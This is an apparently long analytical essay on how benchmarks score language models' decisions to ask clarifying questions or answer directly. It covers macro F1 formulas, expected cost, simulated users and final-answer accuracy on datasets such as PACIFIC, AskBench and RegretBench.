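Macro F1 only makes sense on a mixture of ambiguous and unambiguous turns, but Su and Healey also report it separately for each type, in a table about a version of Llama that received a short written explanation with each conversation. The model's action accuracy was 96.9% on unambiguous turns and 95.6% on ambiguous ones, and its macro F1 over all turns was 0.9484. Its separate macro F1 scores were 0.4922 on unambiguous turns and 0.4888 on ambiguous ones, which could be mistaken for chance performance.

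The low numbers come from the formula. On unambiguous turns there are no justified questions to ask, so ask F1 is 0 whatever the model does. Every direct answer is justified, so answer precision is 1, and answer recall is simply the accuracy *a*. The answer F1 is therefore 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*), and macro F1 is half of that:

Macro F1 within one type of turn = *a* ÷ (1 + *a*)

With *a* = 0.9694, this gives 0.4922, while a perfect model would score 0.5. The same happens on ambiguous turns, with the two actions swapped. Some software leaves an action out of the average if it never occurs, so a perfect model would score 1 and a single mistake would drop the score below 0.5. Accuracy is the better score within one type of turn. It equals ask recall on ambiguous turns and one minus the false-ask rate on unambiguous ones.

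Researchers also use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that some researchers average the F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall and then compute F1 from those averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and rank models differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that use the second formula and finds it harder to interpret.

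The choice of formula matters a great deal for the untuned Llama. Its average precision was (0.333 + 0.808) ÷ 2 = 0.571 and its average recall was (0.003 + 0.999) ÷ 2 = 0.501, so the second formula gives 0.533 instead of 0.450. Always answering scores 0.447 under both formulas if ask precision counts as 0 when there are no questions. Under the second formula, asking three questions in 1,662 turns, two of them needless, would therefore look like a real improvement over never asking. After tuning, the formulas nearly agree, at 0.870 and 0.878. Su and Healey's printed scores match the plain average of the two F1s, and Chen and colleagues define their score the same way.

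### How many turns are ambiguous

PACIFIC's validation set contains 320 ambiguous requests. They make up 19% of the set if the user's reply to a clarifying question counts as part of the original request (320 ÷ 1,662), and 16% if the reply counts as a separate turn (320 ÷ 1,982). Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the second adds 320 turns on which the assistant should answer, and most of these are easy decisions because the user has just supplied the missing information.

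Chen and colleagues seem to include the replies in their count. They report that Gemini Ultra scored 84.5 for accuracy, 77.9 for weighted F1 and 49.4 for macro F1 on PACIFIC. All three scores are consistent with a model that asked 12 questions over 1,982 turns, all of them justified. Always answering would give an accuracy of 83.9% on their count, compared with 80.7% on Su and Healey's.

This makes accuracies from the two papers hard to compare. Zephyr, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 250 conversations, scored 93.1%, slightly above the tuned Llama's 92.8%. But Zephyr made more mistakes, about 137 compared with the tuned Llama's 120. Always answering makes 320 mistakes on either count, so Zephyr made 57% fewer and the tuned Llama 62% fewer. The difference is small, and the models had very different amounts of training data.

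The share also varies across parts of PACIFIC, and is only 14% in the test set when replies count as turns. A paper that reports action accuracy should therefore include the score that always answering would get on the same turns. Ask recall doesn't need this baseline, because adding or removing unambiguous turns doesn't change it.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Accuracy weights a missed question and a needless one equally. A missed question is much worse for a user who is about to put 4,228 into a report, but an assistant that keeps asking may be worse for someone dictating messages while driving.

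Expected cost allows for this. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines it as the average cost over all the cases in a test, after the evaluator has set a cost for each combination of true class and decision. If justified questions and answers cost nothing, a missed question costs *m* and a needless question costs *n*, then:

Expected cost per turn = (*m* × missed questions + *n* × needless questions) ÷ all turns

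Suppose a missed question costs 5 and a needless one costs 1. The tuned Llama's 102 missed and 18 needless questions then cost 102 × 5 + 18 × 1 = 528, or 0.32 per turn. If the costs are the other way round, the total is 102 × 1 + 18 × 5 = 192, or 0.12 per turn. These totals are useful for comparing policies under the same prices:

| Policy | Missed | Needless | Total if a missed question costs 5 and a needless one 1 | Total if a missed question costs 1 and a needless one 5 |
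|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering | 320 | 0 | 1,600 | 320 |
| Always asking | 0 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 6,710 |
| Llama after tuning | 102 | 18 | 528 | 192 |
| Llama with written explanations | 14 | 41 | 111 | 219 |

When missed questions are penalized heavily, always asking gets a lower total penalty than always answering, even though its accuracy is only 19%. The Llama with written explanations makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the ordinary tuned one, but its total penalty is higher once a needless question counts about 3.8 times as much as a missed one. Its explanations may have revealed the gold action, so this comparison illustrates the arithmetic but is not a fair test of the model. The tuned Qwen had 92 missed and 12 needless questions, fewer of each than the tuned Llama, so its total penalty is lower under any weighting.

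Real users may send far fewer ambiguous requests than PACIFIC contains, and the formula can be rewritten to allow for that. With *p* as the share of ambiguous turns:

Expected cost per turn = *m* × *p* × (1 − ask recall) + *n* × (1 − *p*) × false-ask rate

On PACIFIC, the tuned Llama failed to ask nearly six necessary questions for each needless one it asked. If only 5% of requests were ambiguous and its error rates stayed the same, then in 1,000 turns it would fail to ask about 16 necessary questions and would ask about 13 needless ones. Even a false-ask rate of 1.3% could therefore account for almost half of the mistakes in a product where most requests are clear.

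A justified question also takes up the user's time. The same formula works if every question, justified or not, incurs the penalty *n*. This adds the same fixed amount to every policy's total and lowers the effective penalty for a missed question from *m* to *m* − *n*, because asking would also have incurred *n*.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost over averages such as macro F1 for all tasks where a system has to choose between categories. Accuracy is the special case that gives both mistakes equal weight. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on ambiguous and unambiguous turns, is another special case. On Su and Healey's turns, it counts a missed question as heavily as 1,342 ÷ 320 = 4.2 needless ones. A researcher who reports balanced accuracy has therefore also chosen a weight, probably without meaning to. Nobody knows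 the right weights, but trying several at least shows whether the ranking depends on them.

The penalties also imply when the model should ask. If it assigns a probability *q* to a request being ambiguous, it should ask when *q* is greater than *n* ÷ (*m* + *n*), where *m* is the penalty for a missed question and *n* is the penalty for an unnecessary one. This threshold is about 17% when missed questions are penalized five times as heavily as unnecessary ones, and about 83% when the penalties are reversed.

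*CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) addresses this trade-off for questions about a cancer database. "How common are TP53 mutations in lung adenocarcinoma?" can refer to all mutations that change the protein or only those that cut it short, and the figures may differ. The system calculates the result under both readings and asks only if the results differ by more than 10% in relative terms or by more than 5 percentage points. The results differed that much for only 115 of 330 pairs of readings.

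On 120 test questions, half of which needed clarification, their system missed none of those that did and asked 13 needless questions. When a simpler text classifier replaced the language-parsing step, the system missed one and asked two needless questions. The classifier version was more accurate, at 97.5% against 89.2%, and the full system is better only if one missed question is worse than 11 needless ones, which might be true in cancer research. But the comparison depends on a single missed question, and with only 60 questions that needed clarification, the full system could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

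### What makes a question worth asking

People seem to weigh similar downsides when they decide whether to ask. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as a customer walking into a bar and asking "What drinks do you have?" Participants could name one kind of drink, list everything, or ask what the customer wanted. The list had either four or eight drinks. In some cases the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and in others the customer was almost certain to want a particular one of the two.

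Uncertainty about the customer made people ask more often when the list was long, but had no clear effect when it was short. With a short list, they tended to name everything on it instead of asking.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available reply is, on average, than the reply a person would give if they knew what the customer wanted:

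Expected regret = sum over goals of P(goal) × (value of the best reply for that goal − value of the chosen reply)

Naming the right kind of drink is worth 1 and naming the wrong kind 0. Listing everything is worth 1 minus the effort of the list, estimated from the participants' choices at about 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. When the customer could want either kind, naming one is worth only about 0.51 on average. The best reply to the long-list question is therefore to list everything, which is worth 0.68 and has an expected regret of 0.32.

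If the customer probably wants a soft drink, naming only the soft drinks is worth about 0.83 and the regret falls to 0.17. With the short list, naming everything is worth 0.89 and the regret is 0.11, whether or not the customer's wishes are clear. With these values, the fitted formula gives a probability of asking of about 62% for the long list when the customer's wishes are unclear, 49% for the long list when they are clear, and 44% for the short list in both cases.

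In their second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 118 people requests for action and varied how much harm a mistake would do. A low-stakes mistake was opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and a high-stakes one was breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when a request had two possible meanings instead of one. A third meaning made no clear difference, and higher stakes added only about 4.5 points. These ratings are of imagined behaviour, and people might be more careful when a mistake could do real damage. The experiments also didn't vary how much trouble asking would be, so they don't show how many needless questions people would accept to avoid one mistake.

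The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on what happens next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant in conversations that continued after a wrong answer, so the user could correct it. The assistant's method, REVOIR, accounted for these corrections and asked fewer questions, because a correction could take less effort than a question. A method that asked whenever the model was uncertain enough used up to 12 clarifications and still got fewer answers right. Relying on corrections makes sense only when the user can spot the mistake, which was not the case with the guessed 4,228 for cream.

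Whether to ask also depends on the person's other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks and share one human. Searching for a missing detail leaves the person free to help with another task, but asking lets the agent work on another task while it waits. A fixed label can't reflect this, because the same question may be worth asking on one day and not on another.

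### Pricing a whole conversation

A single ask-or-answer label says nothing about a model that asks five questions where one would do. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built RegretBench to price the whole conversation. Each request has several possible meanings, one of which is secretly the user's. The model may ask up to five questions in its own words before it answers, and its reward is:

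Reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model ends up with the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't. A deduction grows with the number of tokens, or pieces of words, the model writes. Penalties apply when, for example, the model asks a question that doesn't separate the possible meanings, keeps asking after the meaning is clear, or fails to commit to an answer.

Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the reward of the model. The planner is a program that chooses among the same possible questions as the model, with the same penalties for asking them. Normalised regret is regret divided by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer, so a model scores 0 if it does as well as the planner and 1 if it does no better than answering at once.

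| Model | Success | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and lost a third of the reward. By this measure, Scout would have done about as well by answering straight away. The best models gained less than half as much from asking as the planner did.

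K2-Think V2's huge loss needs a more cautious interpretation. It asked three times as many questions as Gemini, but its token penalty was 33 times as large, so most of that penalty must come from long outputs. If those tokens include reasoning that the user never sees, the score reflects computing expense more than user annoyance. The ranking also depends on the exact penalty per token. Gemini and GPT-4.1 are practically tied, and a lower penalty would put Gemini clearly ahead because it succeeds more often. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that an extra question may be preferable in high-stakes uses.

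RegretBench also leaves out half of the two-by-two table because Ta and colleagues kept only requests that need clarification. An assistant that opened every conversation with a question would never be penalized for an unnecessary first question, so the false-ask rate still has to be measured with other data.

### Whether models answer too early

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that models consistently answer before asking enough, especially later in a conversation. They tested ten models on 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with six continuations that vary the simulated user's behavior. The gold action is to answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to say more, and to ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

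The ten models' average action accuracy across the six kinds of user ranged from 57.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 77.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.8%, GPT-4.1 72.1% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 64.2%. A model that always asked again would score 67%, because asking again is the gold action for four of the six kinds of user. Qwen2.5-7B and o3 were the only models that scored lower than that.

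Separating the two kinds of mistake gives a less uniform picture than "too early". These percentages are derived from the accuracies that Luo and colleagues print:

| Model | Answers too early on the first turn | Answers too early after the user's reply | Asks needlessly after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 7% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 6% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 19% | 45% |
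| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 12% | 45% |
| o3 | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 56% | 15% |

Every request is ambiguous on the first turn, so the only mistake a model can make is to answer too early. After the user's reply, most of the models in this table asked needless questions far more often than they answered too early. For six of the ten, needless questions made up the majority of mistakes at that point, even though only a third of the conversations could produce them. Claude and Gemini often kept asking after the user had already given a precise reply. Qwen2.5-7B does fit the conclusion, and o3 fits it to some extent.

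The decline over later turns may also come largely from the scoring. For all ten models, the reported second-turn accuracy is within one percentage point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average across the six users. A second turn seems to have counted as correct only if the first was correct too. A model that chose correctly 80% of the time on every turn would get three turns in a row right only 51% of the time.

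Newer tests do find that models ask too little, at least during a larger task. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on web research with ambiguous requests. The average F1 for detecting ambiguity was 45.3% with a neutral prompt and 64.9% with one that guided the models towards clarification. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, or about one question every 14 tasks.

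*NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks involving NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns something. Of the 15 models tested, 12 completed more than 70% of the ordinary artificial tasks, but ten solved at most three of the ten artificial tasks that required a clarifying question. There are so few clarification tasks that failing them would barely lower a pooled success rate, so the benchmark's main score gives equal weight to tasks the agent should complete, tasks it should decline and tasks it should ask about. Across all 13 clarification tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 and a DeepSeek model solved six, which accounted for most of the gap between their overall scores.

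## Simulating the user and judging the final answer

When a model replies "Which year are you asking about?", the evaluator can score the decision to ask but has no answer to score until the model gets a reply. Recruiting people to reply in every test would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a second language model, called the simulated user.

### Running the conversation to its end

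Chen and colleagues use a loop with four steps:

1. The model under test replies to the user's request.
2. A classifier labels the reply as a question or an answer.
3. If it is a question, the simulated user responds and the loop returns to step 1.
4. If it is an answer, the evaluator scores it against the gold answer and stops.

When the request is for net sales from cream, a successful model goes through the loop twice. It asks for the year, the simulated user replies "in 2018 and 2019 respectively", and the model gives the two figures. A model that guesses 4,228 leaves the loop on the first pass, and the evaluator scores the guess.

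Some models would keep asking, so evaluators usually limit the number of turns. *When and What to Ask* introduces AskBench, a benchmark that takes questions from existing tests in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. Half of its requests lack important details. The model gets three turns and has to answer on the third, so it can ask only in the first two. In a sample of 50 of these requests, 3.7 details were missing on average, so a model that asks about one detail at a time will often run out of turns. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) allows ten turns, which would let the same model ask about every missing detail.

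### What the simulated user gives away

Su and Healey's simulated user can give only one of two replies to a clarifying question. GPT-4o checks whether the model's question means the same thing as the gold clarifying question, and returns the gold reply if it does or "irrelevant" if it doesn't.

To succeed, the model therefore has to ask the dataset's own question. In another PACIFIC conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in stock-based compensation. The company breaks this compensation down both by type of award and by category of expense. The gold question is "What type of stock based compensation are you asking about?" and the user's reply is "Sales and marketing", which is a category of expense. A model might sensibly ask "Do you mean by type of award or by category of expense?" A real user could answer that easily, but GPT-4o, simulating the user, might well return "irrelevant".

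The simulated user's prompt also contains the gold final answer, which Su and Healey don't mention when they describe the simulator in the main text. GPT-4o could therefore leak information that the model under test didn't ask for. If GPT-4o added "5,276" to its reply, the model could copy the figure and get credit for it. Such leaks are probably rare, because GPT-4o is allowed only two replies and the tuned Qwen got the right answer after only 18% of its justified questions. But GPT-4o doesn't need the answer to compare two questions, so Su and Healey could have removed it from the prompt. It would be safer still to have GPT-4o output only whether the questions match and have a program insert the gold reply.

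Li and colleagues tell their simulated user what the person really meant, for example "as of December 31, 2019", and let it write its own replies. They also tell it that it does not know the answer and must never give numbers, dollar amounts or percentages. It has to answer one point at a time, in under 20 words, and push back on vague questions.

GPT-4o can't follow the ban on numbers literally, because one of the example replies in the prompt is "Fiscal year 2019." The ban could also block a legitimate reply if the missing detail were a percentage, such as the size of a change in interest rates. Under this design, any question that is specific enough can succeed, even if it doesn't resemble the gold question.

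AskBench's simulated user has a checklist of the missing details and reveals only those the model asks about. Its instructions don't cover vague questions, and they don't limit the user to one detail per reply. These are the replies that the three prompts call for:

| The model asks | Su and Healey | Li and colleagues | AskBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold question | The gold reply, word for word | The missing detail, in the user's own words | The missing detail, in the user's own words |
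| "Can you provide more details?" | "irrelevant" | "What specifically do you need?" | No rule |
| A sensible question the dataset didn't foresee | "irrelevant" | An answer, if the intent covers it | An answer, if the hidden details cover it |
| About two missing details at once | The gold reply, if GPT-4o sees a match | One detail | Both details |

A model that packs all its questions into one message would therefore do well on AskBench and badly with Li and colleagues' user.

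The set-ups also treat lucky guesses differently. Su and Healey's final accuracy counts a direct answer to an ambiguous request as a failure even if it is right. AskBench counts such an answer as correct and reports separately whether the model had obtained every missing detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of AskBench's incomplete requests correctly, but it had all the details in only 12.4% of cases. Many of the questions are multiple choice, which makes guessing easier.

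Chen and colleagues' simulated user for AmbigSQL reveals much more. Its prompt includes the target database query, which is the answer, and an instruction to respond with a rephrased request. In their example, the user asks "what is the county?" and the assistant asks whether they want a list of all the counties. The user replies that they want the county of the campus "California State University-Chico", so the assistant gets the full request despite asking a poor question. With a user like this, success after asking depends mostly on whether the model can write the query.

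Dutta and colleagues restrict their simulated user to a fixed set of preferences, which it reveals only when the model asks about them. It answers any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a similar rule, and its simulated user answers repeated questions with "I mentioned that earlier".

But Dutta and colleagues' simulated user also corrects wrong answers by stating every preference the answer got wrong, so a model can learn several missing details at once by guessing badly. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 reached 63.5% accuracy with no instructions about asking and 59.8% when told to ask about ambiguity. Accuracy hardly reflects that the model made nearly three times as many wrong assumptions in the first case and took more than twice as many turns in the second.

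### One model as user and judge

In AskBench, a single Qwen3 model labels each reply, plays the user, records which details the assistant has obtained, and scores the final answer, so one misunderstanding can affect several of these tasks. For example, if the model mistakes a question about when a patient's pain started for one about the patient's age, it may reveal the age and then record it as properly obtained.

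The same Qwen3 model supplied the rewards when the researchers trained their own assistants, so those assistants may have learned to suit that model in particular. To check, the researchers had three judge models score the same 50 conversations. Each pair of judges agreed in 96% to 98% of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but agreement on the checklist of details was only 60% to 80%. Another outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, still ranked the trained assistant above the two models they compared it with. Verdicts on the final answer therefore seem fairly stable, but the record of what the assistant found out is less stable.

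They also tried two other models as the user on those 50 conversations. The wording of the replies was about equally close to the reference text, but they don't report whether the assistants' success rates changed.

### When the simulated user gets it wrong

Li and colleagues did measure the effect on success. They replaced GPT-4o with two smaller Qwen2.5 models, gave each the same information about what the user meant, and trained and tested their 7B assistant again:

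| Simulated user | Answer F1 | Ask recall | False-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 85.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 46.2% | 13.0% |

The 7B simulated user worked nearly as well as GPT-4o. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference of 0.012 in F1 could easily be chance.

F1 was much lower with the 3B simulated user, but the user changed in both training and testing, so either could be the cause. Ask recall helps separate the two, because a model decides whether to ask its first question before the simulated user has said anything. Unhelpful replies during testing therefore can't have lowered ask recall. Its fall from 87.3% to 46.2% must come from training, where asking helped less because the replies were often wrong.

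Li and colleagues also checked eight ambiguous cases by hand. The 7B simulated user's reply matched the intended meaning in all eight, and the 3B simulated user's in only one. In one case, the assistant asked "Which period?" and the intended period was the first quarter to the second, but the 3B model replied "Fiscal Year 2019". That is the example reply in the prompt, so the model may have copied it. In another case, the intended meaning was selling and administrative expenses, but the 3B model replied "Research and development". An assistant that then correctly looks up research and development is still marked wrong because of the simulated user's error.

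Eight cases are enough to show that the 3B user was unreliable, but too few to show that the 7B user was reliable, since its true rate of faithful replies could still be as low as about 63%.

Larger checks of other simulated users have found many errors. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, cites earlier findings that the simulated user in τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants, made errors in 40% to 47% of the conversations checked. In a successor to τ-bench that placed tighter limits on what the user could do, the rate was 16% in one domain. *MultiVerse* limits its own simulated user to answering questions from a list of hidden details and correcting some stated mistakes. Human reviewers found no rule violations in 97 of 100 conversations.

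### Scoring the answer

Once the model has answered, the evaluator has to decide whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues use token overlap, which compares the words and numbers in the model's answer with those in the gold answer. Precision is the share of the model's tokens that appear in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold tokens that appear in the model's answer, and F1 combines them. Su and Healey instead have GPT-4o read the conversation, the gold answer and the model's answer, and say only "yes" or "no". The two methods can disagree about the same reply. Here the gold answer is 5,276 for 2018 and 4,228 for 2019:

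| Model's answer | Token-overlap F1 | What a careful judge should say |
|---|---|---|
| 5,276, 4,228 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 4,228, 5,276 | 1.00 | No |
| 5,276 | 0.67 | No |
| Net sales were 5,276 in 2018 and 4,228 in 2019 | 0.33 | Yes |

Token overlap ignores order, so it gives full marks to the swapped figures. It also penalises the clearest answer for its extra words. Li and colleagues reduce this penalty by telling the model to give only the value, but a model that adds words anyway will lose marks even when its figures are right.

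Chen and colleagues score PACIFIC with DROP F1, a version of token overlap that is stricter about numbers and comes from a 2019 reading benchmark. If the gold answer is "35 acquisitions" and the model outputs "36 acquisitions", ordinary token overlap gives 0.5 because one of the two words matches, but DROP F1 gives 0 because the number is wrong. DROP F1 still ignores the order of a list, so it wouldn't detect the swapped figures either.

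A judge model can mark an answer correct despite a paraphrase or different formatting, and can take the word "respectively" into account. It can also be wrong, and Su and Healey don't report how often GPT-4o's verdicts matched a person's. The high agreement between AskBench's judges is reassuring, but the judges may share some errors.

For AmbigSQL, the evaluator runs the model's query and the gold query on the database and compares the results. This is the most objective of these methods, since two queries can look different and both be right. A wrong query occasionally passes by luck. For example, a query that counts only American airports gives the right total if the database contains no others.

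On Abg-CoQA, Chen and colleagues measure how close the model's answer is in meaning to the gold answer, which can hide a contradiction. In one of their examples, the model asks whether the user means "that morning or the night before". The user says the night before, but the model's answer is about "that morning". Chen and colleagues mark the answer as correct, presumably because the rest of it matches the gold answer.

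### The first reply or the last

Chen and colleagues calculate F1 at two points in the conversation. The turn-level score, PACIFIC's official metric, compares the model's immediate reply with the gold reply, whether that is a question or an answer. The conversation-level score compares only the final answer with the gold answer, so the wording of a clarifying question is not scored.

The choice of score can change how two models compare. On PACIFIC, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt that spelled out the two actions had a turn-level score of 65.6, while a Zephyr model fine-tuned on 50 conversations had 57.8. When scored at the end of the conversation, they were nearly tied, at 61.4 and 61.3.

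Li and colleagues seem to have confused turn-level and conversation-level scores when comparing their model with Chen and colleagues' best one. They list the older model's F1 as 0.681, which is its turn-level score, beside their own 0.795 for final answers. The older model's conversation-level score was 0.657. When Li and colleagues retrained their method on the same Zephyr model, it scored 0.709, so its lead is 5.2 points, not the 2.8 points calculated from their table.

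The corrected gap still doesn't show how much better the newer method is, because the simulated users were different, one paper used DROP F1 and the other ordinary token overlap, and Chen and colleagues trained on only 250 conversations. Li and colleagues warn that the evaluation protocols differ. Su and Healey's 31% for their tuned Qwen is even less comparable with these scores, because their scoring requires the gold action and gives no partial credit.

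AskBench shows that a single change of rules can sharply lower a model's score even when its knowledge of medicine and mathematics stays the same. In the benchmark's strict mode, the model has two turns, and it fails if the first contains anything other than clarifying questions. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on incomplete requests fell from 56.7% to 5.5%, and the researchers' own trained model fell from 61.5% to 27.1%. On requests that contained a false claim, Gemini fell from 84.0% to 1.0% because it answered on the first turn in 387 of 400 cases.

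### How real people differ

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people on τ-bench's shopping tasks, such as changing or returning an order. GPT-4o, the assistant throughout, completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing the simulated user therefore moved the score by 8.9 points, a gap that would look like real progress if it separated two assistants.

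The comparison with people used 18 tasks on which GPT-4o had succeeded 50% of the time on average with a simulated user. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. These averages are close, but the results for individual groups of tasks differed more. With people, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five. Some of this difference is expected, since tasks that fail five times in a row will include a few that failed by chance.

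The assistant also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that testing with a single simulated user can't reveal.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. Making simulated users more realistic may help. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), giving the simulated user a profile of a person's knowledge and writing style raised the correlation with human judgments of assistants from 0.61 to 0.77.

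Unlike these studies, *Is That Clear?* was specifically about clarifying questions. In it, 180 people faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation. The researchers assembled each recommendation from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

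| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

In the smart-lock task, the assistant might ask about installation and learn that the person wanted to install the lock themselves. It would then recommend a lock they could install, but with a two-week delivery time when the deadline was one week. People accepted 60% of recommendations when a fault like this was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in another part. The questions may not be the only reason for the difference, because the parts the assistant had asked about also followed the person's stated preference.

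The stakes were low, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. But the faults were also fairly easy to find, since the requirements stayed on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error, such as the wrong figure copied from a table. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user, which corrects the assistant's wrong answers, is therefore probably much more vigilant than most real users.

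## Final-answer accuracy when the model took the right action

When a simulated conversation ends, the evaluator knows whether the model was right to ask or answer, and whether its final answer was correct. Su and Healey combine these facts in two scores:

Final accuracy = turns with the right action and a correct final answer ÷ all turns

Conditional final accuracy = turns with the right action and a correct final answer ÷ turns with the right action

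Guessing 4,228 for cream therefore lowers final accuracy, but conditional final accuracy leaves the turn out.

### Splitting final accuracy in two

Let *N* be the number of turns, *R* the number with the right action, and *S* the number with the right action and a correct answer. Since *S* ÷ *N* = (*R* ÷ *N*) × (*S* ÷ *R*), it follows that:

Final accuracy = action accuracy × conditional final accuracy

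This holds for any model and any group of turns, so it can be used to check published numbers quickly. On ambiguous turns, Su and Healey's tuned Llama gives 0.6813 × 0.2844 = 0.1938, and their tuned Qwen gives 0.7125 × 0.1798 = 0.1281. Both products match the final accuracies in their paper.

Like the counts for the decision to ask, the number of correct answers follows from the rates. Llama asked 218 justified questions and answered correctly after 28.44% of them, which is 62 correct answers.

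| Tuned model | Turn type | Turns | Right action | Right action and correct answer | Conditional final accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ambiguous | 320 | 218 | 62 | 28.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama | Unambiguous | 1,342 | 1,324 | 503 | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama | All | 1,662 | 1,542 | 565 | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen | Ambiguous | 320 | 228 | 41 | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen | Unambiguous | 1,342 | 1,330 | 475 | 35.7% | 35.4% |
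| Qwen | All | 1,662 | 1,558 | 516 | 33.1% | 31.0% |

Action accuracy can't be more than 1, so final accuracy can't be higher than conditional final accuracy. Su and Healey state the reverse, that final accuracy is "guaranteed to be no smaller". This is only a wording error, because their main results all obey the identity and they later describe the conditional score as the higher one.

The identity works only if final accuracy gives no credit for lucky guesses. If a correct answer counts even after the wrong action, there is another term:

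Share of correct final answers = action accuracy × conditional final accuracy + (1 − action accuracy) × accuracy after the wrong action

Chen and colleagues score final answers this way, so dividing their scores by action accuracy gives the wrong result. On AmbigSQL, Gemini Ultra chose the right action 60.7% of the time and ended with a correct query 54.7% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first would suggest that it succeeded after 90% of its right actions. But it wrote a correct query only 77.0% of the time even when given the gold clarifying exchange, so some of its correct queries must have been guesses.

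### Where the failures are

The counts divide each tuned model's 1,662 turns into four groups:

| Outcome | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Right action and correct answer | 565 | 516 |
| Wrong action | 120 | 104 |
| Justified question, then a wrong answer | 156 | 187 |
| Clear request answered directly, but wrongly | 821 | 855 |

Llama failed on 1,097 turns, and in 977 of them (89%) it had taken the right action. Su and Healey conclude from results like these that the main bottleneck is answering after clarification.

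Most of Llama's failures were wrong answers after the right action, but most of those wrong answers had nothing to do with clarification. In 821 of the 977 cases, the request was clear, as with "How about ProBugs Kefir?", and Llama rightly answered directly but got the answer wrong. Only 156 failures came after a justified question, which is 14% of all Llama's failures and not much more than the 11% caused by wrong actions.

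Conditional final accuracy isolates how well a model answers after clarification, as Su and Healey say, but only on ambiguous turns. The overall figure is 36.6%, but 1,324 of the 1,542 turns it covers involved no clarification, so it mostly measures how well Llama reads tables and does arithmetic.

Their claim is better supported if only ambiguous turns count. Llama failed on 258 of these, 102 times because it didn't ask and 156 times after asking. Qwen failed 92 times because it didn't ask and 187 times after asking. Both models therefore failed more often after asking, although some of those failures began with a bad question, which still counts as the right action.

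Both models also did worse after asking than when they answered clear requests. If Llama had been right after 38.0% of its justified questions, its rate on clear requests, it would have had about 83 correct answers instead of 62. By the same calculation, Qwen would have had about 81 instead of 41. The extra difficulty of ambiguous turns therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 21 for Llama and 40 for Qwen, out of 1,662 turns.

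The low score on clear requests is surprising because an older system answered much more accurately on this dataset. In a test that covered only answering, a version of Deng and colleagues' 2022 system exactly matched the gold answer for 64.7% of the validation questions. Exact matching is also a strict standard, since it would reject "148,502" when the gold answer is "$148,502". GPT-4o, the judge in Su and Healey's test, would probably accept that answer.

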